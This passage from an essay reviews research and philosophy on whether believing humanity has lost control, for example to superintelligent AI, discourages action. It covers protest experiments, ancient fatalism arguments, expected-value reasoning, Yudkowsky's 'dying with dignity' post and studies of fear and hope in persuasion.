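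### Changing people's minds about whether protest works

Experiments can separate cause from effect, but researchers have run few on protest and even fewer on anything as large as a threat to humanity. In one of the more hopeful results, Philipp Jugert and colleagues reported in 2016 that raising people's collective efficacy made them feel more capable themselves, which in turn strengthened their intentions to act for the environment. People may therefore get some of their self-efficacy from their group, and losing faith in the group may also weaken their faith in themselves.

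Because people don't always act on their intentions, Anspach and Draguljić also recorded what people did. In March 2020 they showed 685 Americans aged 18 to 30 a message about plastic waste, and 852 American women a message about school supplies for poor children. Each message described a successful movement started by either one person, a group like the reader's own or an organisation. A control group saw no message. Participants could then sign a petition, ask for information about volunteering or donate part of their one-dollar payment.

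Messages about one person or about the group raised every kind of efficacy in both experiments. The gains were modest, less than a point on a 0-to-12 scale for self-efficacy and group efficacy, partly because the control group already scored around 9. People with higher self-efficacy said they were more willing to do all three things, which counts against the idea that self-efficacy matters only for private problems. But very little of this carried over into behaviour. In the school-supplies experiment, people with higher self-efficacy were more likely to sign the petition, and people with higher group efficacy were more likely to donate. In the plastic-waste experiment, efficacy had no detectable effect on behaviour.

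Apart from any effect through efficacy, all three plastic-waste messages made people less likely to ask about volunteering. Anspach and Draguljić do not know why. Free riding is one possibility, since a reader who learns that a movement is already succeeding may conclude that her help isn't needed.

The experiments that bear most closely on the belief that protest is hopeless come from Britain. Dono, Ayanian and Tausch, in *A fight against all odds?* (2025), recruited 443 people for two experiments and analysed the answers of 436. The first sample was mostly young women, with an average age of 21, and the second was a broader group with an average age of 41. Everyone read two news articles. One described real climate protests that had either succeeded or failed, and included an invented expert explaining why protest does or doesn't work. The other described the police as either respectful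 or aggressive towards protesters.

Reading about successful protests rather than failed ones raised people's ratings of the political efficacy of protest by 0.61 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.69 in the second. But the two groups of readers showed no statistically significant difference in their willingness to join lawful protests or rule-breaking ones such as road blockades, although the difference for lawful protests came close in the first experiment (p = 0.057).

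Dono and colleagues did find indirect effects. In the first experiment, people who read about successful protests believed more strongly that protest builds the movement, and those who believed this were more willing to protest lawfully. In the second, the indirect effect was through participative efficacy, which averaged 3.14 out of 5 among readers of the hopeful article and 2.76 among readers of the gloomy one. (The paper's abstract swaps the two experiments.) These effects are weaker evidence than they look because the articles changed the intermediate beliefs, but the researchers did not manipulate those beliefs separately, so the link between belief and intention is still a correlation. The second experiment also did not replicate the indirect effect found in the first.

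The missing direct effect is not strong evidence either. If the 2008 correlation of 0.34 were entirely causal, a change of 0.69 standard deviations in belief should change intentions by about 0.23 standard deviations (0.34 × 0.69). Dono and colleagues chose the size of their second experiment to detect a difference of about 0.36, so they could easily have missed an effect as large as the social identity model implies, though they found hardly any difference in that experiment. There was also no neutral article, so we can't tell whether the hopeful one encouraged people or the gloomy one discouraged them.

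In the second experiment, people who identified only weakly with the climate movement also felt *less* moral obligation to act after reading that protests succeed, while strong identifiers felt no less obliged. Dono and colleagues interpret this as free riding, which they think identifying with the movement protects against. They suggest that campaigners who want to recruit outsiders should perhaps talk less about the movement's success and more about what new people could contribute.

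Participants in both experiments also rated their own contribution far higher than Olson would have. A score of 3 out of 5 for participative efficacy is far above the tiny *δ* of one extra protester in a national movement. People seem to be answering a looser question, perhaps whether their effort would count for something. This helps with the puzzle of Ruth, because if she answers the same way, she won't give the near-zero rating that strict arithmetic implies, and she has a motive to join.

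### Nothing to lose

Low efficacy may discourage people from acting, but some researchers think it can also lead them to more extreme action. In *Explaining Radical Group Behaviour*, Tausch, Becker and colleagues (2011) surveyed German students opposed to tuition fees, Muslims in India and Muslims in Britain. On the whole, people who thought their group could get results were more inclined towards petitions and lawful demonstrations, while those who doubted it were more inclined towards extreme action. The doubters may feel they have nothing to lose because they expect nothing from ordinary politics.

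The 2011 result is less general than its reputation suggests. According to Dono and colleagues, low efficacy was most clearly linked to violence. Its link to nonviolent rule-breaking, such as a blockade, was unclear, and if anything such action was associated with higher efficacy.

The German survey of Fridays for Future partly supports the nothing-to-lose idea. Landmann and Naumann asked respondents how effective they thought the protests were, and how acceptable it was to block roads, damage property or do things that might hurt people. With injustice, emotions and other beliefs held constant, people who thought the protests ineffective found such actions more acceptable (a standardised coefficient of −0.20), but they were not significantly more willing to take part in them.

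Without those statistical controls, the relationship reversed, and people who believed in the protests were more accepting of rule-breaking. This is probably because committed activists tend to combine a strong sense of injustice with faith in the protests and tolerance for blockades. The negative link appears only among people who are equally outraged. The typical supporter of road blockades in this sample was therefore more likely to have been on a march than to have lost hope in marches.

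Landmann and Naumann also asked participants whether people could together stop or reduce the climate crisis, which is close to asking about humanity's control over its future. Once other beliefs were taken into account, the answers predicted neither intentions to join nor acceptance of either kind of protest, and participants' views of these particular protests mattered more.

A survey of more committed activists found no sign of the nothing-to-lose effect. For *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions*, Davies-Rommetveit, Douch and colleagues (2026) invited everyone on the British mailing list of Extinction Rebellion, a group known for disruptive climate protests, to take part. They analysed 1,375 replies from the 160,103 people invited. Belief that the movement could achieve its political aims did not predict intentions to take either lawful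 or rule-breaking action. Participative efficacy weakly predicted both, with standardised coefficients of 0.07 for lawful action and 0.10 for rule-breaking. Having been arrested, fined, watched or jailed predicted rule-breaking intentions much more strongly, with a coefficient of 0.30.

Fewer than 1% of the people invited were in the final sample, which had a median age of 63. People who had left the movement because they lost hope had probably left the mailing list too. The survey can show that some people carry on with little faith in victory, but not how many others gave up.

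Uysal and colleagues describe a similar finding from repressive settings, including Russia, Turkey and Hong Kong, where protesters had even less reason to expect success. In research published in 2021, Arin Ayanian and others found that people's intention to act was predicted by the belief that protest would build support and solidarity, but not by the belief that it would succeed politically. People who expect a protest to fail may still see a point in strengthening their movement for later ones, provided they think there will be later ones.

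In a model by Winnifred Louis and colleagues, some people drop out after a movement fails, others try more extreme methods, others work harder at persuading the public, and some redouble their efforts. This list seems right, and it is enough to refute the claim that low efficacy always produces withdrawal, but the model doesn't predict who will respond in which way.

### Despair among people who keep acting

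In *We despair*, a doctoral thesis at Flinders University, Bird (2023) defines political despair as the despair people feel when they are committed to a social or political change but believe the situation will not improve. In her first two surveys, 53.5% of supporters of racial equality in America and 60% of supporters of action on climate change reported despair about the issue. Many of them wrote that nothing they could do would be enough.

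Bird then ran three more surveys on how despair relates to political action. In all three, people who felt more despair did more, or intended to do more, of both conventional campaigning, such as signing petitions and going to rallies, and radical action, such as joining protests that involve confrontation with the police. This held even after she controlled for anger. She had expected despairing people to take more radical action but do less conventional campaigning.

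She also measured a belief that is closer to fatalism than despair is. She asked how much people agreed, for example, that racial inequality will never change, whatever its opponents do. The table shows how both measures correlated with what people intended to do.

| Survey in Bird | Despair and conventional action | Despair and radical action | "Nothing will change" and conventional action | "Nothing will change" and radical action |
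|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial equality, US, June 2020 (158 people) | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Racial equality, US, September 2020 (366 people) | 0.43 | 0.42 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| Climate change, Australia (298 people) | 0.47 | 0.44 | −0.10 | 0.07 |

Despair was positively associated with action in every survey, but the belief that nothing will change was positively associated with action only in the first, which was the smallest and took place at the height of the Black Lives Matter protests.

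That exception deserves little weight, because some of the June respondents may have been answering yes regardless of the question. In the same June survey, people on average answered yes to 23% of the questions about whether they had recently been at a rally that turned violent or had confronted the police at one, compared with 5% in September.

So fatalism and despair relate differently to action. A likely reason is that people despair only of things they care about, and caring leads to action. Despair also correlated strongly with anger in all three surveys. Acting may also lead to despair, since people who have campaigned for years and seen little change have more reason to despair than people who never tried. Oddly, despairing people did not rate their own group as any less capable, and the correlations between despair and group efficacy were all close to zero.

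Bird's surveys provide little evidence about convinced fatalists because they included few of them. In the two larger surveys, average agreement that nothing would change was 2.3 and 2.8 out of 7. She also surveyed only people who supported the cause, which left out anyone who had stopped caring. Bird cites a 1986 study by Diamond and Bachman in which despair about nuclear war was associated with loneliness, withdrawal and less interest in ordinary politics.

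Even among people who are already active, despair may reduce later action. People who felt more despair also reported more burnout, with correlations of about 0.5 in both surveys that measured burnout. Earlier research has found that burnt-out activists often drop out, at least temporarily. Bird tried to break this link in two experiments on climate change. She asked some people to imagine a future in which the crisis had been solved, some to think through concrete steps towards solving it, and some to do both. The exercises gave mixed results on their own, and combining them did not help.

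### When hopelessness stops people and when it redirects them

None of these studies tested the belief that humanity has lost control of its future, so we can only infer how they apply to it. They do suggest that what a person has lost hope in matters a great deal. Omar might think that letters and meetings are useless but that the AI companies would give way to a blockade. He would then have low efficacy for one kind of action but still have a reason to try another. Or he might think that no method would work because the machines are already beyond anyone's control, in which case he would see a blockade as no more useful than a letter, and riskier.

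The research on having nothing to lose covers only people with human opponents. The German students, the Muslims in India and Britain and the climate activists could all embarrass, obstruct or frighten theirs. Pessimism about ordinary politics could therefore lead to disruption, as it has for some climate activists, among people who expect humanity to lose control but think that humans are still making the decisions. Someone who thinks that control has already passed to machines is more likely to withdraw.

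Attachment to a group probably matters as much. Someone who would join only for the result has no reason to act once she thinks it is impossible. A committed member may still act because she is angry, feels that she owes it to her fellow campaigners, or thinks the movement is worth building for its own sake. These motives can survive a loss of faith in victory, as they seem to have done among the Extinction Rebellion subscribers, but people who have them can still become exhausted.

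The same message can therefore affect people in opposite ways. "Petitions will not stop this" might push a committed activist towards a blockade but make a mildly interested reader feel free to forget the subject. "Nothing will stop this" takes away the activist's reason for the blockade too, leaving her only the motives that never depended on winning.

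## Whether lost control is a reason to stop trying

Omar stays at home because he thinks humanity has lost control. Psychologists can explain why this belief would keep someone at home, but not whether it is a good reason to stay there. Philosophers have argued about reasoning like his since antiquity.

### The idle argument

The best-known ancient version of this argument is about illness. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, calling one won't help. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Cicero, in *de Fato*, reports that philosophers called this the idle argument, because anyone who followed it would do nothing. *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995) points out that some readers still take it seriously.

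Critics aimed the argument at the Stoics, who held that fate determines everything. Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, replied that some events are fated only in combination with others. It makes no sense to say that Laius will father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with a woman, or that Milo will wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. Similarly, a patient may be fated to recover by calling a doctor. The call is then fated too, and a patient who doesn't call has no reason to expect to get well.

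The mistake in the idle argument is the step from "it will happen" to "it will happen whatever I do". The philosopher G. A. Cohen made a similar point about Marxism in 1986. Marx and Engels thought that socialism was inevitable and also urged workers to fight for it, which looks inconsistent. Cohen replied that they expected socialism to come because of what workers would do, just as an army of overwhelming strength is sure to win but still has to fight.

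Marx and Engels were confident of a good outcome, whereas most political fatalists today think a good outcome is impossible. Some think it was always impossible. Others think only that present circumstances rule it out, perhaps because a movement has lost too often or no group is strong enough to bring about the change. Someone who thinks the AI companies are too powerful to stop this decade is a fatalist of this milder kind, and an election or a scandal could change her mind.

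Chrysippus's reply works well against the belief that humanity *will* lose control to superintelligent machines. Somebody has to build, fund and switch on the machines, and other people have to let it happen. The loss would result from human choices, as the birth of Oedipus did, so whether it happens depends on what people choose.

The reply is much weaker against the belief that control has already gone. Chrysippus accepted that some fates are simple, meaning that they happen whatever anyone does. Cicero's example is that Socrates will die on a certain day. Someone who thinks that machines or extraterrestrials already decide everything important believes that humanity's future is similar, with the outcome equally likely whatever people do. This is a claim about causes rather than an inference from fate, so only evidence about causes could refute it.

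Ancient readers were divided over Chrysippus. Aulus Gellius reports in *Noctes Atticae* that Chrysippus had no patience with wrongdoers who took refuge in fate as if in a temple. He also reports Cicero's view that Chrysippus never solved the underlying problem. Alexander of Aphrodisias, a follower of Aristotle who wrote around 200 AD, attacked the Stoics at length. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) argues that many of his objections are unconvincing but that one version of the idle argument succeeds.

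Alexander also argued, on practical grounds, that it is safer to assume one has some influence. If fate decides everything, a person who wrongly thinks that some things are up to her does no harm by it. But if some things are up to her and she thinks that none are, she will neglect things she could have done.

### What a one-in-ten chance is worth

Trying does cost something, though, and Alexander's advice gives no way to weigh the cost. A simple model does:

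value of acting = *p* × *Δ* × *S* − *c*

Here *p* is the chance that humans still have influence over the outcome, *Δ* is how much the action would lower the risk if they do, *S* is what is at stake, and *c* is the cost.

Suppose that *S* is the lives of the eight billion people now alive, and that a year of campaigning would lower the chance of everyone dying by one in a hundred million if humans still have influence. Suppose the cost is the two lives that the same time and money would have saved if spent on preventing malaria. All these numbers except the population are invented to show how the model works.

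| Confidence that control is lost | *p* | Expected lives saved | After subtracting the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 80 | 78 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 8 | 6 |
| 97.5% | 0.025 | 2 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.8 | −1.2 |

If Ruth is certain that humans still have influence, her year is worth 80 lives before costs. If Omar is 90% confident that they don't, his is worth 8, but he would still do more good by campaigning than by giving to the malaria charity. He should switch to the charity only if he is more than 97.5% confident.

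This is Olson's inequality, changed to include the chance that control is already lost and to count everyone's life. If Ruth counted only her own life, campaigning would gain her a hundred-millionth of a life, which would not justify a year's work however confident she was that control remained.

The conclusion depends heavily on *Δ*, which nobody knows. If a year of campaigning lowered the risk by only one in ten billion, even Ruth would save 0.8 expected lives and should give to the malaria charity instead. A tenfold disagreement about control therefore matters less than a hundredfold uncertainty about how well campaigns work. *Δ* could even be negative if a clumsy campaign persuaded governments to race for superintelligence.

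Large stakes cause a different problem. If Omar also counts people who might live later, and there are a hundred times as many of them, he should keep campaigning until he is about 99.97% sure that control is lost. If there are enough future people, he should keep campaigning at almost any level of confidence. Some philosophers take results like this as a reason to distrust multiplying tiny chances by enormous stakes.

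The model also assumes, too strictly, that effort is worthless once control is lost. People who could no longer prevent a machine takeover might still delay it or make life under it more bearable. Climate campaigners reason this way when they say that every fraction of a degree matters. Such benefits would add to the value of acting even if Omar were right about control.

When Ruth should campaign depends on how *p* will change. Suppose she thinks that *p* is 0.5 today. If it will still be 0.5 in five years, her year of campaigning is worth 40 lives whenever she does it, and she loses nothing by waiting. If it will have fallen to 0.1, the year is worth 40 lives now and only 8 later, so she should campaign first and give to the malaria charity afterwards. A belief that the opportunity to act is disappearing can sound as gloomy as a belief that it has already gone, but it is a reason to hurry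 rather than to do something else.

### Whether danger makes prevention less attractive

So far this section has treated the stakes as the same however likely extinction is. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that people who come to expect extinction will care less about the future and so have less incentive to prevent it.

In their model, humanity has the same chance *M* of dying out in every period, and each person has the same chance *m* of dying, regardless of age. People have no other reason to prefer the present. Someone who cares only about herself multiplies the value of consumption by (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*) for each period she has to wait, because she may not live to enjoy it. Someone who cares as much about her descendants as about herself, and whose family stays the same size, multiplies it by only 1 − *M*, because births make up for individual deaths but not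 for extinction.

For example, if the parent thinks the annual risk of extinction is 0.1%, she gives a benefit 50 years away 95% of its full weight. If she raises her estimate to 1%, the weight falls to 61%. She would have less reason to plant an orchard for her grandchildren, and this part of the argument is sound.

Growiec and Prettner do not derive the claim about prevention from their equations, because nobody in the model can change *M*. They argue for it when they discuss the results, and they make an exception for measures that people believe would work. That exception covers most of the cases that matter, since few people would pay for a measure they thought useless.

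We can test the claim by adding prevention to the model. If each year of human life is worth the same, and the annual risk is always *M*, then humanity's future is worth 1/*M* years, which is 1,000 years at a risk of 0.1% and 100 years at 1%. The next table shows how many years humanity would gain from a programme that halved the risk.

| Annual risk of extinction | Gain from halving it for one year | Gain from halving it for good |
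|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every year | 0.5 years | 1,000 years |
| 1% every year | 0.5 years | 100 years |
| 1% this year, then 0.1% | 5 years | 1,000 years |

The paradox appears if both the danger and the programme to reduce it are permanent. Halving the risk for good is worth a tenth as much at 1% as at 0.1%, because at 1% humanity would not last long anyway. But if the danger is high only for a short time, halving it during that time is worth ten times more at 1% than at 0.1%. Someone who thinks humanity has to get through one dangerous period while it learns to build AI safely therefore has more reason to pay for prevention when the risk goes up.

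The extra impatience may also be small compared with the impatience people already have. Growiec and Prettner report that economists who model whole economies typically use a discount rate of about 5% a year, and that the average in experiments on individuals is about 33%. Raising the rate from 5% to 6% lowers the weight of a benefit received in ten years from 61% to 56%. But the effect would be large for someone who expected extinction within a decade or two. Growiec and Prettner have no data on whether such people do become impatient.

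The argument also applies only to extinction. If machines took control but people lived on and had grandchildren, an orchard planted today would still bear fruit for those grandchildren.

### Projects that need a future

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks that the end of humanity would undermine much of what people do today, including things they could finish in time. In *The Afterlife* (2012), lectures that became part of *Death and the Afterlife*, he asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. By "afterlife" he means other people living on after one's own death.

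The asteroid would horrify most of us partly because it would kill people we love. To remove that reason, Scheffler borrows a second scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile but nobody dies early. He conjectures that people in such a world would lose confidence in many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and stop caring about them. He finds it plausible that "widespread apathy, anomie, and despair" would follow.

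Cancer researchers would be among the first to lose motivation, because a cure may be decades away and would mostly benefit people not yet born. Scheffler thinks that artists, scholars and people who keep up traditions might lose it too, since they tend to assume they will have an audience or successors. He is less sure about pleasures such as food and music. He expects relief from severe pain to matter as much as ever, and friendship to keep much of its importance.

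Scheffler distinguishes the claim that people *would* stop caring from the claim that they would be right to. If the researchers were offered a drug that made them falsely believe humanity would survive, they would probably not think that taking it made their work worthwhile again. This suggests that people take the value of their work to depend on humanity's actual survival and not just on their belief in it. Scheffler acknowledges that they could be wrong about this.

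Susan Wolf thinks much of this loss of motivation would be mistaken. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Death and the Afterlife*, she accepts that news of humanity's coming end would be disorienting, but sees no good reason why people should not eventually "snap out of it" and go on making beautiful things, learning and helping each other. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, also argues that value and meaning might survive in both scenarios.

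In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman imagines a sculptor, Alice, carving an ice sculpture for a one-evening exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and nobody will photograph it or discuss it afterwards. If Alice learns that humanity is infertile, the same guests will enjoy the sculpture just as much, so Timmerman thinks she would be mistaken to value it less. He adds that most people's projects are meant to benefit people already alive, and that those who lose a project such as cancer research could take up another just as meaningful. They might still be right to lament the end of humanity.

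Timmerman's example is convincing for ice sculptures and dinner parties, but less so for someone who has spent thirty years on cancer research and can't easily replace that work. Neither he nor Wolf needs to deny that people would despair, since they are arguing about whether people should. Scheffler's prediction about what people would do is guesswork, as he says himself, and a novel is poor evidence for it.

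None of this gives Omar much reason to stop trying to prevent a catastrophe. Scheffler's scenarios make extinction certain, whereas Omar allows a 10% chance that humans still have influence. If Scheffler is right about how much people depend on future generations, the value of much of what people do now is at stake, as well as people's lives. Scheffler calls it good fortune that we have more control over humanity's survival than over our own survival after death. He hopes that seeing how much we depend on humanity's survival will make us more determined to act.

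Losing control would probably undermine fewer projects than going extinct. A cure for cancer would still save lives if machines ruled, although a campaign for a better constitution would lose most of its point if no human decision counted. Scheffler also considers whether a new species of non-human persons could replace humanity. He thinks this might offer some consolation but would not seem as good, though AI successionists would presumably disagree.

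### Dying with dignity

A person may accept that a small chance is worth pursuing and still struggle to find the motivation to pursue it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to work on the dangers of superintelligent AI, addressed this problem in a post on 1 April 2022. He argued that humanity was almost certainly doomed, because no one had a workable plan for making such AI safe, and that people should now try to help it "die with slightly more dignity". Some readers took the post as a joke because of the date, but landfish, a user of the forum LessWrong, had heard him say basically the same things on other days.

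Yudkowsky's point about motivation is that doubling a tiny chance of survival seems to achieve nothing, since after rounding it only goes from 0% to 0%. He therefore proposed measuring effort by the logarithm of the odds of survival. If *q* is the chance that humanity survives, then

dignity = log₂(*q* / (1 − *q*)),

and doubling the odds always earns one point. An effort that raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about as many points as one that raises it from 50% to 67%.

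These points are a poor guide to what an effort is worth. In the expected-value model, the second effort is worth about 167 times as much as the first, because it adds 16.7 percentage points instead of 0.1. Yudkowsky seems to accept this, since he wrote that he had fought hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, and that he was now trying a little less hard.

Dignity points rank plans correctly if each plan has a known effect, since whatever raises the odds of survival also raises its probability. But they can rank plans wrongly if one is a gamble. Suppose humanity's chance of survival is 1%, and a safe plan would raise it to 2%. A risky plan would either raise it to 5% or lower it to 0.1%, with equal probability. The risky plan gives humanity the better overall chance, 2.55%, but it loses half a point on average, while the safe plan gains one. Someone who compared the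 plans by their average points would choose the safe plan, even though it is more likely to end in extinction.

Yudkowsky also wanted to stop people from deceiving themselves. Someone who can't bear the likely outcome may assume that some obstacle will disappear, reasoning that everyone is doomed otherwise. If she makes three such assumptions, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of being true, she is planning for a world with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real. He also warned against desperate or unethical schemes, which he expected to fail. In his view, if humanity does survive, it will be because people stayed realistic and were ready to use unexpected luck.

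*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* presents the idea as a way around a weakness in human psychology. People who see no decent chance of success often do nothing, when they should do whatever has the best chance. They may lie in bed depressed, or spend a large salary on short-term pleasures. Changing that tendency would be ideal, but people have rarely managed to. On this reading, Yudkowsky gives Omar a goal he can achieve rather than a new reason to act.

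In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, landfish accepts the strategy of maximising the log odds but finds "dying with dignity" a demotivating target, objecting that the phrase makes people think of terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. Instead, landfish proposes an approach from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly works out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and plays as if one of them will come up. She knows she will probably lose but keeps trying to win until the game is over.

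Other users saw a danger in this. Unlike a card player, who knows what is in her deck, nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive. People who think they have found the only one may take reckless risks for it and ruin others they had not noticed. Plans that do enormous damage are also much easier to think of than plans that solve the problem, so even a few reckless readers could do more harm than many sensible ones do good. Another user defended Yudkowsky's wording, arguing that people can often tell which of two plans is more dignified even when neither seems to have a chance of working.

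There is little evidence on which wording motivates people better. landfish mentions a leading AI safety researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail, but admits to not knowing how common this is. Nearly two years after Yudkowsky's post, MIRI (2024) published a strategy that put policy and communications ahead of research, so its staff were still looking for a remedy.

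## Experiments with fear, hope and a reduced sense of control

Since the early 1950s, psychologists have run experiments that frighten volunteers, usually to test whether fear makes people brush their teeth, stop smoking or drive more carefully. These experiments are not about humanity's future, but some of them vary a belief that can keep people from acting, that nothing they could do would work. Other researchers have compared gloomy and hopeful messages about climate change, or have tried to lower people's sense of control directly.

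### Fear with and without a remedy

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In every study, one group saw a message designed to frighten them, and another saw a milder message, a neutral one or nothing. The first group's attitudes, intentions or behaviour were, on average, 0.29 standard deviations closer to the message's advice (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). The average person shown the frightening message was therefore closer to the advice than about 61% of the comparison group.

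Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested whether a frightening message needs an efficacy statement, which assures readers that the remedy works or that they can carry it out. They found that messages without one work less well, but found no support for the strong claim that they backfire. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) gives the 2015 average effect for the 92 samples with an efficacy statement as 0.43, which implies roughly 0.2 for the rest.

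Peters, Ruiter and Kok had reached a more negative conclusion in 2013. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour, which left six. In these, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Bigsby and Albarracín give the effect of threat when efficacy was high as 0.31, and the average effect of fear on behaviour as 0.11, which was not statistically significant. In a post on Sciencer (2016), Peters argues that earlier reviewers were not strict enough about which studies they included. He thinks an experiment can show whether fear works only if it also raises people's confidence that they can remove the threat.

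Findings differ partly because studies measure different outcomes, and attitudes are easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and finds that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that a frightening flipchart about tetanus did not affect how many people got vaccinated.

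The rest of the disagreement is about what counts as low efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared messages with and without an efficacy statement. But people who read no such statement may still be confident in the remedy, as most smokers already know that quitting would help them. Suppose that half of a message's readers think the remedy works and respond with an effect of 0.4, while the other half think it doesn't and don't respond. The average effect is then 0.2, close to the figure implied above. Tannenbaum and colleagues would call this message weakly effective, and Peters and colleagues would say that it works only on people with high efficacy. Both would be right, but the message wouldn't affect Omar, because he doesn't think the remedy works.

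Some experimenters have tested the same threat with high and low efficacy. These are five examples from Tannenbaum and colleagues' data.

| What the message recommended | People (low efficacy, high efficacy) | Effect of fear with low efficacy | Effect of fear with high efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking help for bulimia | 22, 22 | −0.60 | 1.40 |
| Using condoms | 30, 30 | −0.19 | 0.76 |
| Quitting smoking | 277, 278 | −0.01 | 0.81 |
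| Avoiding tobacco (adults) | 31, 38 | −0.34 | 0.27 |
| Taking exercise | 40, 40 | 1.42 | 1.22 |

In four of the five, fear helped only when efficacy was high. The exception is exercise, perhaps because people already know that exercise is healthy and how to do it. The negative effects come from groups so small that the effects could easily be due to chance, so they are poor evidence that fear backfires. The experiment on quitting smoking is big enough to take seriously on its own, and it supports Peters and colleagues.

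Bigsby and Albarracín separated the two kinds of efficacy in 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.35 if they said that the remedy works and 0.18 if they didn't. Telling people that they could carry out the remedy added nothing detectable, although only one of the 84 papers had varied this separately. In 19 comparisons where experimenters had varied the efficacy information in a frightening message, it made a much larger difference, about 0.8. Response efficacy, the belief that the remedy works, therefore seems to matter a good deal, and it is the kind that a belief in lost control weakens most directly.

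A few experimenters have told people that the remedy is unreliable. In 17 comparisons of this kind, the frightening messages still had an average effect of 0.23, not significantly different from that of messages that didn't say whether the remedy works. However, the warnings about the remedy were mild. One message told readers that they could catch HIV even while using a condom, which is true but leaves condoms well worth using. The result may not apply to messages telling people that nothing would help them.

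The effect of fear also varied by topic. It averaged 0.55 for cancer but only 0.06 for environmental and social concerns, which were tested in 11 comparisons with 2,228 people. One reason may be that nobody can solve such problems alone. This gap is only suggestive, though, because Tannenbaum and colleagues found no reliable difference between topics.

There is little evidence that a message can be too frightening. In 21 samples, strong fear did about as well as moderate fear, with a difference of −0.05 (−0.34 to 0.24). This result averages over people with high and low efficacy, so it only weakly tests Witte's extended parallel process model, in which people turn away once the threat outweighs their efficacy. But Bigsby and Albarracín add that the relationship between fear and persuasion looks curved in newer experiments that follow changes within the same person.

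Researchers still disagree about how well fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* cites seven replies to a 2018 paper in which Kok, Peters and others argued that fear works only in very rare cases. But when people doubt that the remedy will work, the two sides disagree mainly about whether fear does a little good or none.

### Gloomy and hopeful messages about climate change

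Campaigners might do better with hope if fear does little for problems that nobody can solve alone. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave 97 students at Berkeley a news article about global warming that ended with either catastrophe or possible solutions. The catastrophic ending increased scepticism about global warming among students who strongly believed that the world is just. In a second experiment, with 45 people, they used a sentence puzzle to strengthen or weaken this belief, then showed everyone alarming videos. Those whose belief had been strengthened became more sceptical and less willing to reduce their carbon footprint.

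Both samples were small, and the people who rejected the message did so by doubting the danger, which is defensive avoidance rather than fatalism. Omar accepts the danger but doubts the remedy, so a calmer description of the danger might not change his mind.

In *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (2016), Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding found that an optimistic message about carbon emissions motivated people less than a pessimistic one. In 2015 the International Energy Agency had announced that global carbon emissions did not rise in 2014, even though the world economy grew. Two weeks later, Hornsey and Fielding showed some of their 431 American participants an optimistic message about this news and others a pessimistic one about the rapid rise in emissions in earlier years. The optimistic message motivated participants less because it made climate change seem less of a risk and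 less distressing. It also did not make them feel more able to help.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the messages were hopeful about different things. Feinberg and Willer's hopeful ending described solutions that people could still adopt, whereas Hornsey and Fielding's message described progress that had already happened. News of progress can lead people to think that others are dealing with the problem, which may also be why stories of successful movements discouraged Anspach and Draguljić's participants from volunteering.

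Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested a gloomy message on a far larger scale. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven interventions or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One intervention was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. Others included writing a letter for a child to read in the future and reading about effective collective action. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies, and said whether they would share a fact about climate change on social media. Finally, they could complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-searching task, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

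The gloomy message increased people's willingness to share information the most, by 12.1% (94% credible region 9.8 to 14.6). It did so even among people who mostly didn't believe in climate change. The fact they could share was that cutting out meat and dairy at two meals out of three could reduce food-related emissions by 60%. The gloomy message therefore made readers more willing to pass on practical advice, which would be surprising if it had convinced them that nothing works.

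The gloomy message did worse on support for climate policies. Vlasceanu and colleagues found that none of the interventions lowered average support, and that the letter raised it most, by 2.6 points out of 100. But the gloomy message reduced support among people whose initial belief in climate change was very low to moderate (0 to 65 out of 100). This fits Feinberg and Willer's finding that dire warnings can backfire, although here the message backfired among people who already doubted climate change.

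In the tree-planting task, people who read the gloomy message completed fewer pages than the control group across the whole sample. Vlasceanu and colleagues consider learned helplessness as one possible explanation, since planting a tree may seem futile to someone who has just read about an enormous problem. If so, the message made people less willing to work on climate change even as it made them more willing to talk about it.

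Another possible explanation is that participants ran out of patience. Writing the letter and reading an appeal to "work together" also reduced tree planting, though neither was especially gloomy. The interventions that reduced planting took the longest, and the tree-planting task came at the end of the survey. After Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five interventions increased planting, but the gloomy message was not one of them, so helplessness may still explain part of its effect. About half of all participants completed all eight pages of the task, which left little room for any message to do better than the control.

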